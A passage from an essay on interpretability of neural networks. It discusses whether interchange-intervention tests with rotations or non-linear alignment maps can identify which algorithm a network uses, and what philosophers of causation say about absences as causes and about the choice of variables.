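A harder test is whether generalisation can distinguish between two high-level models when researchers know which one a network uses. Sutter and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. The network received three pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the middle pair was equal and at least one of the other pairs was equal too. They considered two ways of computing the answer:

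- "And-Or-And" checks whether the first and middle pairs are both equal, checks whether the middle and last pairs are both equal, and outputs "true" if either check succeeds.
- "And-Or" checks whether the middle pair is equal, checks whether at least one outer pair is equal, and outputs "true" if both checks succeed.

Only And-Or has a separate variable for the middle pair, whose absent value is "unequal". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use And-Or-And in their second layer and others to use And-Or. Rotations identified the right model, but non-linear maps largely failed to:

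| Method built into the network | IIA for that method, rotation | IIA for the other method, rotation | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost no difference |
| And-Or | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | perfect for both |

These scores came from pairs that the search had not used, so success on new examples of the same kind doesn't show which method a network uses. Predicting the network's ordinary behaviour wouldn't show this either, because both methods give the same output for every possible input. It also wouldn't rule out the Soup model, which labels every review correctly.

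Swaps on a different kind of input might separate the two methods, as new names separated trained from untrained models, but the experiment didn't include any. Geiger and colleagues' criterion concerns such inputs, so it remains a reasonable standard, and a map that fails on them is a poor explanation. Passing is weaker evidence, because the result depends on which new inputs the researcher thinks to try. For example, parasite features can control a model's answers to unfamiliar addition problems even when the map is linear.

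### Several explanations under a strict map

Limiting the alignment map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and counted the explanations that passed the usual tests.

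One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. There are many ways to compute this. One is to check that "at least one on" is true and "both on" is false. Another is to check separately for "only the first on" and "only the second on", and output "true" if either holds. On the input (1, 0), the absence of "both on" is a cause of the output in the first method, but the second method has no variable for "both on".

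Méloux and colleagues matched variables to sets of neurons, without any rotation or non-linear map. For two candidate methods, they found 159 matches with a perfect IIA, and both methods had at least one. Across further networks that computed simple logical functions, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

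Some of this variety may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues count the same method found in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a network could hold the same value in several neurons. Their networks also had only two inputs, each on or off apart from some added noise, so the swaps could rule out little. When a network had to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. Larger networks on richer tasks might therefore have fewer alternative explanations, but the researchers argue that this would need to be demonstrated.

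They also question whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If researchers only want to predict and control a network, they may likewise be able to accept several explanations. It's harder to accept several answers to whether a particular absence caused an output, since one explanation may include that absence and another may have no way to represent it.

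### Penalties and comparisons with random networks

Researchers faced a similar problem with classifier probes. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so its accuracy may reveal little about the network. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate that researchers could adapt to alignment maps:

- *Control tasks* measure how well the same probe can memorise arbitrary labels. A map that matches arbitrary targets as well as the real ones is too flexible.
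- *Complexity–accuracy curves* show the score at every level of complexity, so readers can see how much freedom a result requires.
- *Minimum description length* counts the information needed to describe the probe as well as the errors it makes, so a complicated probe has to earn its complexity.

None of these settled the debate about probes. A penalty on description length would count heavily against the full table for Soup, because the table grows with the square of the number of reviews while the description of a subspace stays the same length. But a trained map that captured the rule about soup compactly would avoid most of the penalty.

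An alignment map's complexity also depends on the coordinates used for the activations. If a layer's activations were rewritten with a non-linear function and the later layers adjusted to compensate, a map that had been a rotation would have to become non-linear. The architecture limits such rewriting in practice, so a penalty on complexity isn't arbitrary, but which maps count as simple still depends on the architecture.

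Penalising unnatural activations, as some versions of DAS do, wouldn't exclude the lookup table either. The table has to use vectors that no unaltered input produces, but these can be extremely close to vectors that do occur. After the Soup swap, for instance, the altered vector could be very close to the one for "the food was not good".

Another approach is to compare the result with what the same method finds in random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons at once. The paper proposes testing whether an interpretability method gives similarly impressive results on networks with random weights. For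 B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a trained model and 20 untrained ones all reach an IIA of 100% on the name task with a non-linear map. The p-value is then 21/21 = 1, so the trained model's score is no evidence that it uses the variable. If none of the untrained models matches the trained model's score on new names, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

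The paper tried the test on probes rather than subspace swaps. Probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer of a trained BERT model, but they didn't do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 versions of the model with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions significantly only in the middle layers. The paper also suggests comparing the trained model with one that has a single block reset or one that is partly trained, which would help to show where and when a variable emerged.

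A comparison with random networks can't distinguish between explanations that both depend on training. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, untrained networks often scored above 80% with non-linear maps, while trained networks scored almost perfectly for both And-Or-And and And-Or. Both methods might therefore pass the comparison, although the researchers had built in only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends separating such explanations with more varied interventions and tighter limits on which explanations are permitted. If several still fit, it recommends reporting all of them.

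## Whether an absence is a cause under every description of the network

If several explanations fit a network, the absence of "not" may be a cause of a favourable label in one and not appear in another. Before asking whether the explanations can be reconciled, we need to know whether an absence can be a cause at all. Some philosophers say it can't. If they are right, no choice of axes would make it one.

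### Do absences cause anything?

Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, argues that causation requires a physical process that carries something like energy or momentum. A thrown rock carries momentum to a window and breaks it. If nobody throws a rock, nothing travels to the window, so not throwing one doesn't cause the window to stay intact. Dowe calls such cases quasi-causation. The absence of A quasi-causes B if

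- B occurred and A did not;
- something else, x, caused B;
- if A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with x.

For the review "the food was good", A is a "not", B is the favourable label and x is the rest of the sentence. A swap that supplies the missing negation and changes the label is evidence for the third condition. Dowe could therefore accept the experiment's result but would call the absence a quasi-cause.

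Dowe adds that people often can't tell whether an event is positive or negative. Holding someone's head under water seems to be an ordinary cause of death, but it kills by keeping oxygen out. In a network, people can also mistake a positive event for an absence. In the star-rating example, the neuron's activation is 1 when "not" is absent, and the chip stores this number in a physical state, as it would any other number. Even if the missing word is only a quasi-cause of the rating, the internal state that represents its absence is a genuine cause by Dowe's criterion.

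Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, also denies that absences are causes, because causation relates events and an absence isn't an event. But she thinks absences can explain. Suppose Flora used to water her neighbour's orchids, and they died after she stopped. Beebee holds that the orchids died because Flora didn't water them, even though her failure to do so didn't cause their death. The explanation gives information about what would have happened if she had watered them. A successful swap gives the same kind of information about a network, so Beebee could accept it as an explanation.

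Beebee mainly argues that if absences were causes, there would be far too many of them. The orchids would also have survived if a stranger had watered them, or if a cow had wandered in and spilled water on them. People single out Flora because she normally watered them, and in other cases they single out whoever had a moral or legal duty to act, but Beebee doubts that norms can determine what causes what. She considers counting an absence as a cause only if the missing event happens in a possible world reasonably close to ours, but rejects this because any cut-off would be arbitrary.

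Swap tests face the same problem. The label of "the food was good" may depend on the absence of "not", "hardly" and "supposedly", and a separate swap test could succeed for each. The researcher's high-level model includes negation because the researcher is interested in negation. The test can show that the label depends on the absence of negation, but not that this absence matters more than the others.

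Jonathan Schaffer accepts absences as genuine causes. According to Botterill and Lavelle's *The Absent Relata Problem*, he takes causation to relate four things, so that one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. The gardener's napping rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than bloom, but his napping rather than watching the news did not. An interchange intervention supplies all four terms: the base's value, the source's value, the original output and the output after the swap. The contrast has to be specific because, in the conjunction network, whether changing the first neuron altered the output depended on which input supplied the new value.

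Botterill and Lavelle agree that explanations need such contrasts, and use them to limit the number of relevant absences. If a house wastes energy because its owner left an appliance on, the failure of strangers to turn it off is irrelevant, since the alternative being considered doesn't include strangers coming in to help. But they object to Schaffer locating the causation in the process that would have taken place if the missing event had occurred. Their example is Albert Alexander, a policeman who died of a bacterial infection in 1941 after the supply of penicillin ran out. The lack of penicillin made the difference, but anyone who wanted to save him had to interfere with the bacteria that were actually multiplying in his body.

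Botterill and Lavelle therefore treat "the absence of x caused y" as short for the claim that a situation lacking x caused y and that, in the circumstances, y depended on that lack. In a network, the situation is the complete pattern of activations for "the food was good", and a swap tests which aspect of that pattern the label depended on. Their account also gives a reason to reject the mixed direction in the three-neuron network, since swapping it left the process that had actually produced the output untouched.

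In *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*, Tiehen discusses the view that events are neither positive nor negative. "The gardener's napping" and "the gardener's not watering the plant" might name the same event, in which case only the names are positive or negative. High-level variables fit this view well, because renaming Negation "Plain wording" and exchanging its two values doesn't change the result of any swap.

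Tiehen thinks the two names can't refer to the same event, because of an objection from David Lewis. If the gardener hadn't napped, he might have watched the news, and the plant would still have died. Its death depended on his not watering it, but not on his napping. Tiehen therefore treats not watering as a more general state, which the gardener can be in by napping, watching the news or doing many other things. He also draws on Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should contain the right amount of detail for its effect. By that standard, napping is too specific, because any other way of not watering would have killed the plant too.

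This suggests a use for swaps between inputs that share a value. Inserting the content of "the soup was good" into "the food was good" replaces one way of lacking a negation with another. If the label stays the same across many such swaps, the general state "no negation" has the right amount of detail. If the label often changes, it depends on something more specific. Tiehen acknowledges that the right amount of detail doesn't solve the problem of too many absences. For example, the Queen of England didn't water the plant either.

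These philosophers disagree about what to call an outcome's dependence on an absence, but they all accept that it exists. The dependence can also appear or disappear when we describe the network with different variables, which is a more serious problem for the swap test.

### Two circuits with the same behaviour

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues compare two small circuits for the hierarchical equality task. Each circuit takes four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄, and outputs 1 if the two inputs match in both pairs or in neither.

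In the B circuit, B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

In the D circuit, D₁ is also 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, so it always matches B₁ when the circuit runs normally. But D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing reads D₁.

An invertible recoding matches each state of one circuit with exactly one state of the other. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. To reverse the recoding, let D₁ be B₁, and let D₂ be 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

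Suppose the input is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the first pair is unequal and the second is equal. "Unequal" is again the absent value, and we want to know whether the absence of equality in the first pair keeps the output at 0. The table shows two ways to remove this absence, each written in both sets of variables.

| Change | B₁, B₂ | D₁, D₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Set B₁ to 1 and keep B₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
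| Set D₁ to 1 and keep D₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Setting B₁ to 1 changes the output, but setting D₁ to 1 does not. Both change "the first pair is unequal" to "the first pair is equal", but they hold different things fixed. Setting B₁ keeps the second pair equal, while setting D₁ keeps the two pairs from matching, which requires the second pair to become unequal. Setting D₁ therefore changes both B₁ and B₂, and their effects on the output cancel.

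To imitate setting B₁ to 1 in the D circuit, we have to set D₁ to 1 and also make D₂ depend on A₃ and A₄ alone, so that it is 1 when they are equal. (Geiger and colleagues give these replacements as the way to set B₁ to 0, which seems to be a slip. For that, D₁ would have to be 0, and D₂ would have to be 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ.)

The B variables and the D variables therefore give the same output for every complete state of the circuit, but removing the absence and changing nothing else results in a different state under each description.

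In both circuits, changing the input A₂ from 1 to 0 makes the first pair equal and turns the output to 1. So under both descriptions, the output depends on the first pair being unequal. The descriptions differ in whether an internal variable for the first pair carries that dependence.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that the D circuit doesn't carry out the B circuit's algorithm. D₁ contains information about the first pair, but the circuit doesn't use it to produce the output, and use is one of their conditions for an internal state to represent something. Since they accept even contrived maps as implementations, they attribute the intuition to our sense of what makes a good explanation.

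### Some variable set, or every one

The circuits are an example of a general problem. Woodward (2015) points out in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that many methods of causal analysis lead to different conclusions depending on which variables the researcher uses.

Woodward's 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, developed the interventionist account and defined causes relative to a set of variables. Critics objected that this made causation depend on how people represent the world. In 2008 he replied that only direct causation depends on the choice of variables, since adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. On this view, X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if it is correct to represent X as a cause of Y in at least one set of variables.

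This works well in ordinary cases. Exercise heats the body but also makes it sweat, which cools it. If the two effects cancelled exactly, changing only how much someone exercised would leave their temperature the same. Adding sweating to the variables and holding it fixed reveals that exercise heats the body. Exercise is therefore a cause of body temperature, even for a researcher who hasn't thought of sweating.

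Under the same rule, the unequal first pair in the D circuit is an internal cause of the output, because it is one when the circuit is described with the B variables. But if every invertible recoding provides a legitimate set of variables, absurd causes also qualify. Suppose one neuron, S, is 1 if a review mentions soup and 0 otherwise, and no later layer uses it. Another neuron, L, is 1 if the review is favourable and 0 otherwise, and the output is equal to L. Let W be 1 if S and L are equal and 0 otherwise. Since S and W together determine L, we can describe the layer with S and W instead of S and L.

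For "the food was good", S is 0, L is 1 and W is 0. If we set S to 1 and keep W at 0, S and L must still differ, so L becomes 0 and the label becomes unfavourable. The absence of soup is therefore a cause of the favourable label in this set of variables. The same construction works for any yes-or-no fact that has a neuron like S, and the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps extends the problem to networks without such neurons.

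Perhaps an absence should count only if every set of variables makes it a cause. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, notes that most theories of this kind require only one suitable model, although Ned Hall requires all of them to agree. With unrestricted recoding, however, Hall's stricter rule would exclude almost everything. In the conjunction network, the final sum is

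1.28 x₁ + 0.60 x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the tilted coordinates. We can describe the layer by x₁ and this sum instead of by x₁ and x₂. If we change x₁ and hold the sum fixed, the output can't change, because it depends only on the sum. On this description, the absence of the first feature never matters, although the network's designers built it to depend on that feature. "Some set" thus lets in soup, while "every set" excludes the clearest example of a relevant absence.

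### Which variables are apt

The natural reply is that only apt variables count, meaning those suited to a causal analysis of the system. Woodward assumes that some choices of variables are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the 2003 version of interventionism lacks effective constraints on variables. As a result, she says, it either has no reason to prefer high-level explanations or recommends ones that are too abstract.

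One plausible condition is that the variables vary independently across real inputs. This rules out describing the conjunction network by x₁ and the sum. For the input (0, 1), setting x₁ to 1 while holding the sum at 0.60 requires x₂ to be about −1.13, which no input produces. S and W meet the condition if the data contain favourable and unfavourable reviews both with and without soup, since all four combinations then occur. Both sets of variables for the equality circuits also meet it. The condition may also exclude sensible variables, such as those for the two price bounds in the Alpaca experiment, since no price can fail both.

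*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses another condition, that an intervention on a variable shouldn't be ambiguous. Total cholesterol is a familiar example of the problem, because raising "good" cholesterol and raising "bad" cholesterol can affect health differently. In the conjunction network, the condition counts against pairing the first feature with the first neuron, since "set it to its present value" could mean 0.94 or 0.60, which give different outputs. The tilted axis has only one present value. But the condition doesn't exclude soup, because changing S while holding W fixed always reverses the label.

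McDonald identifies three conditions that philosophers commonly assume. A variable's values must exclude one another, they must cover all the possibilities, and different variables must stand for distinct things, with no logical, conceptual or part–whole connections between them. S and W meet the first two conditions. W may seem to fail the third because its definition mentions S, but someone who started with S and W could define L as "1 if S and W are equal", and then L would seem to fail. The third condition therefore doesn't determine which variables to start with.

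McDonald argues that whether a model is accurate depends on which possibilities we consider. In her example, a pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives beside a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. If we hold the factory's production fixed, the chip's being red caused the peck, because any red chip there would be scarlet. If we allow for crimson chips, being red isn't enough to make Alice peck. McDonald concludes that a causal claim holds only relative to such a range of possibilities, which she calls a modal profile.

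What counts as an absence also depends on which alternatives are possible. "Not red" means cyan in the factory yard but any other colour elsewhere. Similarly, if "not" is the only negation in a dataset, a subspace for that word and a subspace for negation in general give the same results, but the two may behave differently once the data include "never" and "hardly". A claim that the absence of negation caused a label is therefore incomplete until the researcher says which alternatives are possible.

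None of these conditions excludes the soup variables. Allowing only variables that are components of the network, such as neurons, would exclude them. W isn't a component, and holding it fixed while changing S means changing L as well. But this restriction would also exclude the tilted axes, because moving along one of them changes both neurons. The condition needs to allow variables that are spread over several neurons but exclude ones like W.

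Restricting the recoding to linear maps achieves this. Suppose D₁ and D₂ are the activations of two neurons, and the network outputs 1 when D₂ is above 0.5. To make D₁ and D₂ behave like B₁ and B₂, a swap has to do both of the following:

- With base (0, 0) and source (1, 0), the second pair is equal in the base. Making the first pair equal should therefore raise D₂ above 0.5.
- With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the second pair is unequal in the base. Making the first pair equal should therefore lower D₂ below 0.5.

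In both cases the source minus the base is (1, 0), so a linear swap adds the same vector to each base. It can't raise D₂ in one case and lower it in the other. Linear maps can therefore isolate the variable for the first pair in the B circuit but not in the D circuit. The same argument rules out the recoding with soup, which has the same structure. Linear maps still allow the tilted axes and the description by x₁ and the sum, but the requirement of independent variation rules out the latter.

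The choice of linear maps still needs a justification. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues that scientists should justify their variables by the measurements and modelling techniques available to them. By that standard, the fact that gradient descent can learn a rotation is a good reason to use one. But this fact is about researchers' tools and gives no reason to think that the network uses the resulting variable. Geiger and colleagues mention that later parts of a system can easily read linearly encoded information, which is a reason that concerns the network itself. They also note that some neuroscientists consider linear maps too permissive, while others consider them unnecessarily strict.

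### An invariant fact, a relative fact or a useful description

Whether an internal absence caused an output seems to depend on how we describe the network, because in the two circuits the answer changes with an invertible recoding. Some related facts hold under every description. The output depends on whether the first pair of inputs is equal, and each complete internal state leads to the same output whichever variables we use. A swap also gives the same result if we rewrite both the subspace and its complement for the new coordinates. But these facts don't establish that the absence of equality inside the network was a cause by itself, because that depends on what else we hold fixed.

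The opposite conclusion is that causal claims about absences are only useful descriptions. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a forum post on interpretability, argues that researchers have to define their variables before causal analysis, and that no formal method can validate the definitions. It treats the restriction to linear maps as another modelling choice that only human judgement can support. It recommends defining each variable in ordinary language, checking by hand that examples and interventions match the definition, and publishing the labelling procedure.

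That is good advice for a variable like Negation, since researchers may disagree about whether "the food was hardly good" contains a negation. But a subjective choice of variables doesn't make the results subjective. Once people have chosen where to draw a city's boundary, the number of residents inside it is a matter of fact. Similarly, once a researcher has paired the first feature of the conjunction network with the first neuron, one swap in sixteen fails, whatever anyone prefers.

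The best-supported conclusion, which lies between the two, is that an internal absence is a cause relative to a class of alignment maps, a choice of what to hold fixed and a range of possible inputs. Once these are settled, the network determines whether the absence is a cause. McDonald takes a similar view of causation in general. There are real causal structures but no single correct one, and people choose which to attend to but not what causes what within it. This explains the two circuits without treating either answer as a mistake. If all invertible maps are allowed, the D circuit has an internal variable for the first pair, and the absence of equality there is a cause of the output, but the circuit has no such variable if only linear maps are allowed.

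However, the class of maps must be chosen carefully, because rescaling a neuron can change whether any rotation passes the test. A claim relative to rotations therefore depends partly on how the network is written down. Using all invertible linear maps instead removes this dependence.

A fact of this relative kind can also be less informative than it sounds. The carry experiment by Sutter and colleagues suggests that "some linear map makes the absence of a carry change the answer" can be true even if the model adds without using that variable. On Botterill and Lavelle's account, the swap must also act on the process that actually produces the output. Geiger and colleagues further require an explanation to predict behaviour on new kinds of input. Neither requirement follows from the choice of a class of maps, so researchers must test each separately.
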